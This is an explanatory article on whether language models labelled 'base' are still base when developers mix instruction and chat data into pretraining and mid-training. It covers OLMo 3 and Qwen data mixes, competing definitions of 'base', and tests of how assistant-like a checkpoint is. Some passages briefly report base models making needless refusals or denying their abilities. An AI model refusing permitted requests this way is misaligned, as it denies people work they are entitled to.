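# Whether base models pretrained on instruction data are still base models

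## What a base model is and how instruction data entered pretraining

A base model is a language model that its developer releases after pretraining and before post-training. Pretraining is the long first part of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Post-training is the shorter part that turns it into an assistant, or chat model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers use base models as starting points for training experiments and as a reference point for measuring what post-training changed. Some also use them to generate text in many different voices. These uses depend on the assumption that a base model has not yet learned to be an assistant, which has become doubtful because developers now often include instruction data in pretraining. Instruction data is text written as a request followed by a suitable response, such as chat transcripts and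 question-answer pairs. Many models released as "base" therefore answer questions and follow instructions, and some refuse requests.

### Continuing a document and answering a request

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For a training text x₁, …, x_T, pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the loss

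L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. To generate text, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Pretraining uses the same next-token prediction loss for a novel, a forum argument or a transcript of a helpful assistant. A base model is therefore "trained only to predict the next token" no matter how much instruction data it saw, and researchers can infer little from that description about how the model will behave. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step of post-training, minimizes the same loss on instruction data, commonly counting only the tokens of the response. A developer who mixes instruction data into pretraining is in effect doing some of the supervised fine-tuning early.

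In 2022 it was easy to show the difference between a base model and a post-trained one. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gives the example of a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, might carry on with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if the request were a line on a webpage. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to Earth.

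OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes how InstructGPT was trained. Human labellers wrote good answers to customers' prompts, which OpenAI used for supervised training, and then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings to predict which output a labeller would prefer, and used reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards outputs with high predicted reward. This took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, yet labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. OpenAI interpreted post-training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to draw out with prompts alone.

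A user who wants an answer from a base model has to write a document that the answer would naturally continue. Few-shot prompting does this by placing several solved examples before the question. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave its base model three question-answer pairs before the test question, because base models do not reliably follow a bare instruction. The chat version of the same model received only the question, inside its chat template. A chat template separates the user's turns from the assistant's with different fixed markers for opening the user's turn, closing it, and opening the reply. These markers are usually special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that developers reserve for this purpose and that ordinary text does not contain.

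### The stages of a training run

A training run has more stages than pretraining and post-training, and instruction data mostly enters at a less familiar one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a whole run, with data and code, for the OLMo 3 models of the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The models have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Main pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger. Web pages made up 76% of the mix and academic PDFs about 14%, and most of the rest was code and mathematical text. Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. A third stage, of 50 or 100 billion tokens with many long documents, increased the length of text the model can take in from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. The base model is the model at the end of that stage. Post-training then consisted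 of supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion model, everything up to the base release took about 47 days, and the first round of post-training took about nine.

Mid-training is a recent term, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition. Its working definition is any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The data often includes code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text mixed with general text. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe mid-training as a series of annealing-style phases. Annealing means lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the weights, towards zero near the end of pretraining.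 Annealing and mid-training usually coincide, so one developer's "annealing mix" is often another's "mid-training mix".

Data from this late period can affect a model more than its volume suggests. Ettinger and colleagues focused their search for leaked benchmark questions on mid-training and the long-document stage, citing earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

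A checkpoint is a model's saved weights at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints, and the "base model" is the one they choose to publish under that name. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) released thousands of intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 with *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, and OLMo 3 also comes with its intermediate checkpoints. Researchers can therefore use a checkpoint from before mid-training, which is close to a clean baseline because nobody deliberately gave it instruction data. Few developers release such checkpoints, though Arcee AI published one among its Trinity models.

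### Instruction data added on purpose

Assistant-like text reaches a base model most directly when the developer chooses to include it. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a choice for Qwen2, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. As with previous Qwen models, the developers added "high-quality multi-task instruction data" to pretraining to improve instruction following and in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, and few-shot prompting depends on it. The report's account of the pretraining data doesn't state how much instruction data was used, which tasks it covered or when in the run it was added. The report describes the Qwen2 base models as "pre-trained but unaligned to human preferences". The label "base" is correct by that definition, which requires only that the model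 has not yet been aligned and places no limits on its pretraining data.

OLMo 3 allows a much closer look, since Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the mid-training mix. Grouped by kind, with the sums rounded, it looks like this:

| Kind of text | Tokens (billions) | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and academic PDFs | 32.4 | 32% |
| Code | 20.0 | 20% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 | 19% |
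| Synthetic question-answer text | 13.9 | 14% |
| Thinking traces (worked reasoning before an answer) | 8.3 | 8% |
| Instruction sets | 6.1 | 6% |

The last row combines 5 billion tokens from Flan, a large set of academic language tasks recast as instructions, with 1.1 billion from the supervised fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an earlier post-training recipe. Text that one project assembled to make a chat model therefore went into the pretraining of the next base model. The two instruction sets make up 6% of the mid-training mix. Including question-answer text and thinking traces, most of which should count under the definition above, raises the share to about 28%. Either amount is a small fraction of the whole run, and the 6.1 billion tokens from the instruction sets are only about a thousandth of the 6 trillion used in training. A claim that a base model's training data contains "under 1%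 instruction data" can therefore be accurate but uninformative unless it also gives the share in the last stage.

The team kept such data out of main pretraining for two reasons. There is seldom enough structured task data to matter when training on trillions of tokens. Task data also has an outsized effect on evaluation results, which would have made it hard to tell whether other data sources were any good.

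The OLMo 3 team ran short trial anneals on the Tülu data with and without the chat template's special tokens. With the tokens included, the resulting model kept emitting them in its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. On CruxEval, a test of predicting a program's inputs or outputs, the score fell from 32.89 to 18.91. Most of the decline occurred because the scoring software could not parse the answers. When the team wrote the same template in ordinary text, the scores stayed near the original, at 46.02 and 29.65. For the final mix, they removed both the template and the special tokens and separated the messages with blank lines. The released OLMo 3 base model was therefore trained on over a million instruction examples without chat markers, and a checkpoint that handles a chat template badly may still have been trained on plenty of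 instruction data.

### Why developers do it

The most obvious reason to include instruction data in pretraining is to raise benchmark scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on a 100-billion-token mix that included instruction data and thinking traces, and another on the same number of tokens without them. The first model scored higher in every group of base-model tests. Its average was 50.7, compared with 48.8 for the second, and the largest gain was in mathematics, where it scored 48.7 compared with 43.1. The comparison does not separate the effect of instruction data from that of thinking traces, which probably account for much of the gain in mathematics. The team also ran it before removing benchmark questions from the mix, and Flan turned out to be among the most contaminated sources, so some of the improvement may come from having test questions in the training data.

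Much of the remainder may be training on the test task, which means training on data that resembles a benchmark's task or format without containing its items. One OLMo 3 source consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. A chat model wrote them under constraints modelled on the instructions given to human annotators of reading-comprehension datasets. This source raised scores mainly on reading-comprehension benchmarks. Training on the test task can be justified. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether removing dangerous biology from pretraining data removes the knowledge from the model. It included instruction-like data in an annealing mix of about 50 billion tokens so that its models would be familiar with the kind of task used to test them. Without this data, a low score might have meant only that the model could not handle the question format.

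Yang and colleagues give two reasons for including instruction data in pretraining: better few-shot performance and better instruction following. The first seems plausible, because training on texts made of many solved tasks in a row gives a model practice in continuing such texts. But they report no experiment that isolates this effect.

Developers also want to prepare the model for post-training, especially reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that earn a reward, so it can't improve a model that never produces a gradable attempt. Ettinger and colleagues say that they included instruction data and thinking traces to prepare the model for post-training, and they cite work suggesting that certain reasoning habits in a base model are associated with better progress under reinforcement learning. They also briefly fine-tuned a model trained on each candidate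 data mix to see what kind of chat model it would become. The average score after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 with the first mix to 37.3 with the fifth, but much else changed between those mixes, so the rise can't be credited to the instruction data. The tests do show that the team chose pretraining data partly by the chat model it would produce, which makes developing the base model an early stage of building an assistant.

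Some late-stage changes are unrelated to assistants. *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) lists several recent models whose developers gave extra weight to mathematics, code and science in the annealing phase, and others whose developers added long documents.

### Text that chat models wrote or selected

A developer can leave out every instruction dataset and still pretrain on text written by a chat model. Synthetic data is now "a standard component" of training, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026). In one common method, rephrasing, developers give a chat model a web page and a prompt to rewrite it, for instance as a tutorial or as questions with answers, and add the output to the corpus. The chat model supplies the phrasing and the order of explanation for facts taken from the page.

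Yang and colleagues used earlier Qwen models to synthesise pretraining data for Qwen2. In OLMo 3's mid-training mix, 57 billion of the 100 billion tokens come from sources the team labels synthetic. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI chat model, turned Reddit posts and comments into multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. Some of this text has the form of instruction data, but some, such as rewritten code, does not. The two routes therefore overlap, but saying that a checkpoint was trained without instruction data is different from saying that it was trained without synthetic data.

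Chat models and chat data also influence which human-written pages survive filtering. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* used the chat version of Llama 3 to score about half a million pages for educational value, trained a small classifier on the scores and discarded 92% of the data to produce FineWeb-Edu, a widely known web corpus. The OLMo 3 team trained its own quality classifier, using several instruction and chat collections as examples of good text, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. One of those collections was WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. OLMo 3's main pretraining stage contains no deliberately added instruction data, but its web pages were selected partly for resembling such collections. How far this selection moves a model towards assistant behaviour is unknown.

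### Chats and machine-written text on the web

Since ChatGPT's release, people have posted its answers online, sometimes as whole conversations but more often as articles or comments with no sign of their origin. Web crawls collect this text whether or not the developer intends it. Hugging Face measured how often phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model", appeared in each release of Common Crawl, the public web archive that most pretraining corpora start from. The frequency stayed roughly constant until the crawl of early spring 2023, then rose steeply. Hugging Face calls this measure a proxy, since people also write "delve" and much ChatGPT text contains none of the phrases.

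More recently, Pew Research Center ran an AI-text detector over 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl for *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026). Of 10,000 pages sampled in July 2026, about 10% showed signs of AI authorship, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Pew put the share at over one third among pages published after ChatGPT's release. The share was around 9% on .com domains in early 2026 and about 1% on .edu and .gov domains. Detectors mistake some human-written pages for AI-written ones and vice versa, but a cruder measure also suggests that AI use has grown. In Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, the frequency of a list of AI-typical words rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026.

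These figures include machine-written text of every sort, with no separate count of chat transcripts. A product description drafted by a chatbot may pass on some of the chatbot's style, but unlike a transcript, it doesn't show a user talking to an assistant. Token for token, the web is probably a weaker source of assistant behaviour than a mid-training mix that includes Flan, but it is the hardest source to exclude. The web data in OLMo 3's main pretraining ends in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, so even a checkpoint from before mid-training was trained on some ChatGPT output. *Clean baseline* therefore has to mean a checkpoint trained without deliberately added instruction data. Only a corpus from before late 2022 could come close to being free of assistant-like text, and even that would contain many human questions with human answers.

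For this reason *Position* (2025), a paper on testing reasoning in base models, grants that the boundary between base and chat models is fuzzy in terms of data. It still defends the distinction because pretraining does not deliberately exclude wrong answers and bad arguments, and so is a noisy way to make a model correct.

### What critics say is lost

Critics say pretraining on instruction data has four drawbacks. One is that it makes base models harder to compare fairly. If one laboratory trains on question-answer text late in pretraining and another does not, a gap between their base models' benchmark scores may reflect familiarity with the format and so overstate the difference in ability.

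Instruction data in pretraining also distorts measures of post-training. The usual estimate subtracts the base model's score from the chat model's, so it comes out too low when the base model has already trained on instruction data. Undisclosed data can also make the estimate too high. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning studies on open models with undisclosed pretraining data, where spurious rewards raised scores as much as correct ones did. They suggest that mid-training data containing the evaluation can produce such results.

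If base models are trained on instruction data, interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, may lose a neutral reference. In model diffing, they compare two checkpoints, typically a base model and its chat version, to find what changed inside the model. If both contain a mechanism for refusing requests, it might have come from ordinary human writing or from instruction data in mid-training, and researchers cannot determine which from the comparison alone.

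A model of human text in general can produce many personas (characters or kinds of speaker), and it may be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Critics also fear that training on many assistant replies narrows the range of personas and disturbs the calibration. The evidence on style is mixed. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the oldest base model compared, OpenAI's davinci-002, matched human writing very well on a dimension of style where most other models failed. The researchers thought this likely had to do with its lack of instruction tuning and with its being the last model in the comparison trained without synthetic text. However, the best match overall came from the base version of Llama 3.1, a much newer model.

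## Deciding what "base" must mean for a given use

Whether the critics are right about a particular checkpoint depends partly on what they mean by "base". People use four different criteria, often without saying which. The objective criterion requires that the developer trained the model only to predict the next token. The data criterion requires that pretraining included no instruction data. The stage criterion requires only that post-training has not begun, and the behaviour criterion requires that the model continues text rather than answering as an assistant. All four gave roughly the same result for GPT-3 in 2020, but their results now differ. Qwen2, whose developers put instruction data into pretraining, meets the objective and stage criteria but fails the data criterion, and a model like it may also fail the behaviour criterion.

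### The four criteria

Introductions to the subject often define a base model by its training objective. The European Open Source AI Index, for example, describes a base model as "a text prediction engine" that learns probabilities for the next token. This criterion is too broad, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand instructions with responses and then stops, the model has only ever been trained to predict the next token, yet nobody would call it a base model. The criterion does exclude models trained with reinforcement learning or on preferred and rejected responses.

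The data criterion is stricter, and some apply it more strictly than others. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats davinci-002 as relatively "clean" because nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' outputs. Microsoft AI (2026) tried to meet a similar standard with a new model, MAI-Thinking-1. The company used no synthetic data from language models in pre-training, tried to remove AI-generated text from the sources it collected, and avoided open training datasets. Both standards concern synthetic text rather than instruction data. Microsoft's filter would keep a page of questions and answers written by a teacher, even though it shows requests followed by responses, and would reject an encyclopedia article by ChatGPT, which doesn't. Outsiders can rarely check either standard, since few developers publish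 their corpora.

The label "base" on most releases follows the stage criterion, which *Position* also adopts. But it is hard to say where pretraining ends. Raschka, in *pretraining vs finetuning vs instruction finetuning*, rejects the amount of data as the boundary, since continued pretraining can use more text than a small model's entire original corpus. He asks instead whether the training creates a broad base model or adapts an existing checkpoint towards a target distribution or behaviour. Mid-training arguably does both. In practice the developer decides where pretraining ends, and can move instruction data into or out of that stage without renaming the model.

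Even the developer's description of a model can be unclear. Alibaba's Qwen team calls Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from 2026, a "pre-trained only model", but the overview on the same page gives the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Perhaps the team copied that line from the chat version. The team also trained the control tokens of the chat template so that users can fine-tune the model without retraining the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. An embedding learns little unless its token occurs in the training text, so the model has probably seen some text in chat format. On the model's discussion page, a user asked Qwen whether the checkpoint would suit research on a new post-training method. The user would accept late pretraining on code, papers or web text, but not on instructions, chats, tool use or worked solutions, which "would confound independent post-training stack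 R&D". The user therefore needed the data criterion, and the word "Base" in the model's name doesn't show whether the model meets it.

Behaviour is easier to observe. In University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*, Ministral-3-8B-Base was asked for three causes of the First World War. It produced a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from 2013, but no causes. By contrast, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of its questions without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often under the same condition, so the paper calls it "a nearly pure base model". But the Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers put the question in a suitable template. The same weights can therefore pass or fail the behaviour criterion depending on the prompt.

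A post-trained model can also continue text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* used GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode, in which the user supplies text without a system prompt, because few other models could write Czech in that mode. According to the study, this was not a true base model, because OpenAI had already trained it by reinforcement learning.

### Two disputes over the label

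Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, had to define "pretrained" to sort models on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by benchmark score. Its *FAQ* defines pretrained models as those trained on large datasets "without task-specific tuning". "Continuously pretrained" models have had further training, often on more specialised data, and chat models have a separate category. There is no category for models whose initial pretraining included instruction data.

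The labels also depended on what developers chose to disclose. clefourrier, in *[Help needed] Re-labelling models to separate different kinds of fine-tuning*, asked users on Hugging Face's behalf to help sort the fine-tuned models by type. The volunteer who did this kept every existing "pretrained" label and sorted the other models by whether their model cards mentioned following instructions. On another leaderboard, a maintainer answered a similar request in *Update model types* by saying that some model cards had too little information to assign a category.

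In *Are Qwen models pretrained or continuously pretrained?*, djstrong noted that Qwen base models scored far above other pretrained models and had a chat template in their configuration files, and asked whether the leaderboard should still mark them as pretrained. Another participant cited IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as length limits. By this user's rule of thumb, base models should score about 15 or less, but Qwen's scored about 40. A third participant entered "What is love?" and got back more questions, then a multiple-choice problem, and finally an exchange between a "Human" and an "Assistant".

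The template is weak evidence, because a developer can ship the same configuration with the base and chat versions. The IFEval gap is better evidence of how the model behaves, but it doesn't establish where that behaviour came from. The sampled exchange is the closest to evidence about the training data, because a model that starts writing chat transcripts unprompted has very likely trained on many of them. However, it is only one sample.

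The developers' report had already settled the factual question about Qwen2, so the remaining disagreement was about the word. When clefourrier retitled the thread to ask about continuous pretraining, a participant objected that the question was whether the models were pretrained or instruction fine-tuned. The objection seems right, because "continuously pretrained" would fit almost any model that has had mid-training, whether the mix contained chats or only mathematics papers. Hugging Face said it had asked Qwen's developers and was waiting for an answer. A copy of the leaderboard's table on Hugging Face lists Qwen2-72B as "pretrained".

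*I thought this was a base model* is a complaint from a user who wanted to fine-tune DeciLM-7B, a model from the company Deci. The user reports that the model denied being able to do the things it was going to be fine-tuned to imitate. "This is no longer a base model but an assistant model", the user wrote, which "defeats the entire purpose of pretraining". The post includes no sample outputs or information about the training data, so it can't establish that Deci used instruction data. Web text containing ChatGPT's disclaimers might produce similar denials. The complaint does show that this user expected a base model to be a starting point without a character of its own, which further training could turn into an assistant or something else. The user also planned to train the denials away, so the model was still usable with extra work.

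### Whether such a model is still base

People who would keep the label point out that the pretraining objective has not changed and that no corpus was ever neutral. Web pages contained exam answers, help forums and FAQs long before ChatGPT, and every developer decides which pages to keep. Anyone who disqualifies a model for its instruction data must therefore set a threshold, and any threshold will look arbitrary. One participant in the Qwen thread claimed, without giving evidence, that Qwen's base and instruct models came from the same training session, and called the approach "totally valid".

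*Position* makes a more specific argument, based on the wrong answers that pretraining does not filter out. A textbook may print an incorrect answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model that writes an incorrect answer may be faithfully continuing such a passage. The paper tested 13 open base models, from families including Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama and Gemma 3, on pairs of short arguments. One argument in a pair would read "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and the other would have "Sam made dinner" as its second premise, which doesn't establish whether Ann had lunch. On 7,600 prompts of each kind, most models usually copied the clause that had not yet been repeated, whether or not the inference was valid. *Position* takes this as a sign that they were following a pattern in the text and not trying to be correct. The experiment included no chat models,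 so it can't show that post-training removes this behavior.

This defence is weaker for the newest base models. *Position* relies partly on the chat template's markers being absent from pretraining, so that they can later signal that a correct response should follow. But Qwen trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on those markers before releasing it. A developer who ends pretraining on question-answer pairs chosen for quality is also selecting for successful answers, much as in post-training, even if the pairs are a minority of the mix.

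The opposing view is that the label misleads, because readers take "base" to mean that nobody has yet taught the model to be an assistant. Pointing out that no corpus is neutral does not answer this objection. A researcher who wants to know what assistant training does to a model needs a checkpoint that has had none, however many human opinions and habits its corpus contains, just as the control group in a drug trial need not be healthy but must not have taken the drug. Arcee AI calls one of its checkpoints a "true base model", which presupposes that buyers no longer trust the plain term.

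A developer can accurately and honestly call a model "base" to describe its stage of training, but the term misleads readers who take it as a description of the training data.

### How close instruction following lies to the surface

The defenders' point about ordinary text raises the possibility that a model could learn most of what it needs for following instructions without any instruction data. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how little further training is needed to bring out the behaviour in two base models of 7 billion weights. They could not rule out instruction data in the pretraining of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024, an early model from the Allen Institute for AI, had stated that they did not intentionally include any.

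The researchers first fine-tuned each model in the normal way on LIMA, a set of 1,030 instructions with good responses. They then fine-tuned a second copy on the same responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string. Written as losses, the two procedures are:

Instruction tuning: −log p(response | instruction)

Response tuning: −log p(response | empty string)

Response tuning shows the model good responses but not which instruction each one answers. In a blog post also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting it to produce "a nonsense model".

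To score the models, the team used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges pairs of answers to the same request, with a correction for length. Each model competed against the instruction-tuned version of the same base model, so 50% would mean equal quality. Every model always chose its most probable next token, and could therefore answer only if an answer was, token by token, its preferred continuation. The team also fine-tuned copies on single narrow tasks, and in one experiment left the weights alone and applied hand-written rules to the output. The win rates were:

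| What the base model received | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,030 responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems with their titles | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 requests for Python code with the code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes with their names | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games with the players' ratings | 2.1% | 6.3% |
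| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not reported |

Hewitt and colleagues checked two ways the models might have accidentally learned the link between instruction and response during response tuning. Some responses begin by restating the request, so they had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 that did. The OLMo model's win rate was then 43.3%, practically unchanged. They also replaced "user" and "assistant" in the template with A and B, and the Llama model still won 41.8% of the time.

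The base models may already have linked instructions to their responses. The base version of Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response meant for another instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. A base model can thus prefer the right answer to a wrong one and still write neither, because it assigns a higher probability to some other text, such as another question. Response tuning raises the probability of answers in general, and the model's existing preference then favors the right one.

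The narrow tasks show that the model doesn't even need examples of suitable responses. Models trained only on poems or mathematics still mostly gave ordinary answers to ordinary requests. A mathematics-tuned model would explain something in prose and then add the four hash signs and the number that end every solution in its training set. The models trained on chess were the exception and answered nearly everything with a chess game.

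For the last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues multiplied the base model's probability for each token w, given the text x so far, by the probability from a small rule-based model:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) rescales the products so that they sum to one. The rules assign scores to tokens, and a score of s multiplies a token's relative probability by eˢ. One rule raises the score of the end-of-response token steadily from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens, because base models tend to run on. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already used. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. It penalises the angle bracket, which base models repeat from the template, and slightly favours list markers and the exclamation mark. It also subtracts 5 from the score of "I", which cuts its relative probability about 150-fold, because the models used it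 to begin needless refusals. The win rate fell from 24.4% to 10.4% without the ending rule, to 14.3% without the repetition rule, and to 16.3% without the fixed changes.

The rule experiment is weaker evidence about clean models than the OLMo results. The team reported it only for Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data is unknown, and adjusted the rules by hand on a set of 56 instructions. The 24.4% win rate is well below parity, and the researchers consider only one of the paper's three sample answers really good. In the OLMo experiments, a model whose developers had not intended to include instruction data began following instructions after training that was not designed to produce this behavior.

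These findings limit what the behaviour criterion can establish. A model that answers questions need not have seen instruction data in pretraining, especially if someone has since fine-tuned it on anything or prompted it carefully. A model that fails to answer may still have the ability. Llama-2-7B with the three rules behaves much more like an assistant, but it has exactly the weights that Meta released as a base model, so its status by objective, data and stage is unchanged.

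Default behaviour is still informative. Without any tuning or rules, both models almost always lost. A checkpoint that answers every bare question, as Qwen2.5 did, behaves differently from them by default, even if a small change could make all of them behave the same way. The criterion works best when it is treated as a matter of degree, applied to a stated prompt, and used as a reason to ask about the training data.

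The experiments also suggest that small amounts of instruction data could have a large effect. If fine-tuning on 1,030 responses or 374 pieces of code can make a base model more likely to answer, the more than a million instruction examples in OLMo 3's mid-training might do so too. The comparison is inexact because fine-tuning examples come last and alone, while mid-training examples are mixed with far more text of other kinds.

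### Choosing the property for the use

For a benchmark comparison, two models need similar amounts of training on the kind of task being tested. Both can have been pretrained on instruction data, and comparing two models with equal training on such tasks may be fairer than comparing one that was trained on them with one that wasn't.

To credit a gain to post-training, researchers need a starting model that has not already received some of the same training. The choice of starting model can also change the finding. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) notes that open projects applying reinforcement learning directly to base models had mostly used Qwen2.5, which already followed instructions and showed habits such as checking its own work. When the researchers trained ten base models from several families, accuracy rose in all of them and responses grew longer in nine, but the models developed differently.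 Conclusions from Qwen2.5 alone may therefore not hold for base models in general.

In model diffing, the base model must be the checkpoint from which the developer trained the chat model. Comparing the two is enough to find what post-training changed, but finding where the assistant's features first came from also requires a checkpoint from before the instruction data. Simulation depends more directly on the model's behaviour. A model trained on some chats may work well if it keeps to the voice of the text it is given, and excluding chats from the training data does not guarantee that a model will work well.

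Further fine-tuning is the use most likely to gain from instruction data. *Position* cites work in which mixing questions with worked reasoning into pretraining improved a model's reasoning even after post-training. Trained control tokens, as in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, also reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. These benefits apply to someone building an assistant, but the DeciLM user wanted to build something else, and the model's assistant habits got in the way.

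| Use | Property the checkpoint needs | Effect of instruction data in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | Practice with the task and format similar to that of the other models | Harmless if equal across models; misleading if unequal |
| Crediting post-training | No instruction data deliberately given beforehand | Hides part of what assistant training contributes |
| Model diffing | Direct ancestor of the chat model; also a clean baseline if the question is where a feature came from | Acceptable for finding what post-training changed; obscures the origin of assistant features |
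| Simulation | Continues varied text in its own voice, without slipping into an assistant's | Tolerable if behaviour tests show no such slips |
| Further fine-tuning | Learns the intended behaviour readily | Often helpful for building an assistant; a possible hindrance for other characters |

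## Measuring how assistant-like a base checkpoint already is

To measure how assistant-like a base checkpoint is, a tester can read its training report, sample text with no prompt, send it plain requests, compare chat templates, ask who is speaking, and count refusals. The checks that take the least work come first. Only the training report can show directly that a developer added instruction data. The other tests measure behaviour, which can also come from web text, the wording of a prompt or the size of the model.

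### The training report and the dates of the data

The report should give the date of the newest web data and state whether any training stage included instruction or question-answer sets, whether chat models wrote part of the text, and whether the developer filtered the text for safety. The key cutoff for the web data is ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Mid-training deserves the closest reading of any stage.

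In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured refusals in three base models. They learned only after publication, from a comment by Lawrence Chan, that developers may filter modern pretraining data or include synthetic text in it, and they then added this to the paper's limitations.

A report that doesn't mention instruction data is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on any. The report on the next model in the family can also help. For example, the Qwen2 report's remark about previous Qwen models is a reason to suspect that Qwen 1.5 was trained on instruction data too.

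### Text from an empty prompt

A base model can generate text from an empty string, given only the token that marks the start of a document, so what it writes depends on its training data and not on a tester's wording. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) samples base models this way and argues that the resulting text mirrors the pretraining data more directly than continuations of a given passage do. If a checkpoint often opens a document with a user's request and then writes a helpful reply, it has probably trained on many such documents.

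The tester should decide what counts as chat-like before sampling a few hundred texts from the checkpoint. A workable definition is a text in which one party makes a request and another answers it, either with speaker labels or in an assistant's voice. It helps to count labelled transcripts, unlabelled question-answer pairs and phrases such as "as an AI language model" separately, because homework sites and FAQ pages contain many unlabelled pairs that chatbots didn't write.

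Searching for set phrases is quick but unreliable. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) searched a benchmark for AI-text detectors for traces of chatbots, using patterns such as "just a language model" and role labels in square brackets. The patterns flagged 20,325 of 56,000 entries. One of them occurred in 94.7% of the texts Claude wrote, while ChatGPT's texts contained very few traces of any kind. A phrase list built from one chatbot's output can miss another's almost completely. Someone should therefore also read a sample of the texts, ideally without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

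Sampling temperature can change the count. At temperature T, the model draws token w with probability proportional to p(w)^(1/T), where p(w) is the probability it assigns to that token. This test should use T = 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Even a moderately low temperature favours the most probable tokens and so over-represents the most common openings. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so an empty prompt produces the same document every time.

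Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found two further complications when they gave models minimal prompts with no topic. Output often decayed into repeated phrases, and each model family strongly favored certain kinds of text. Qwen models frequently wrote multiple-choice questions, while Llama models most often wrote literary text. A run of multiple-choice questions suggests that the training data included exams, but it may or may not have included chats as well.

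The share of chat-like samples is also a poor estimate of the share of chat data in training. Chats are short, so they make up a larger fraction of documents than of tokens, and data from the end of training probably affects the samples more than data from the beginning.

### Plain requests without a template

The next test is to send ordinary requests as bare text, without speaker labels or examples, and count how often the model answers directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of a base model that is asked for the capital of France and might continue by asking for the capital of Germany. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) shows that Ministral 3 3B Base also treats an instruction as text to complete, whereas Qwen2.5's base models answered every question without a template.

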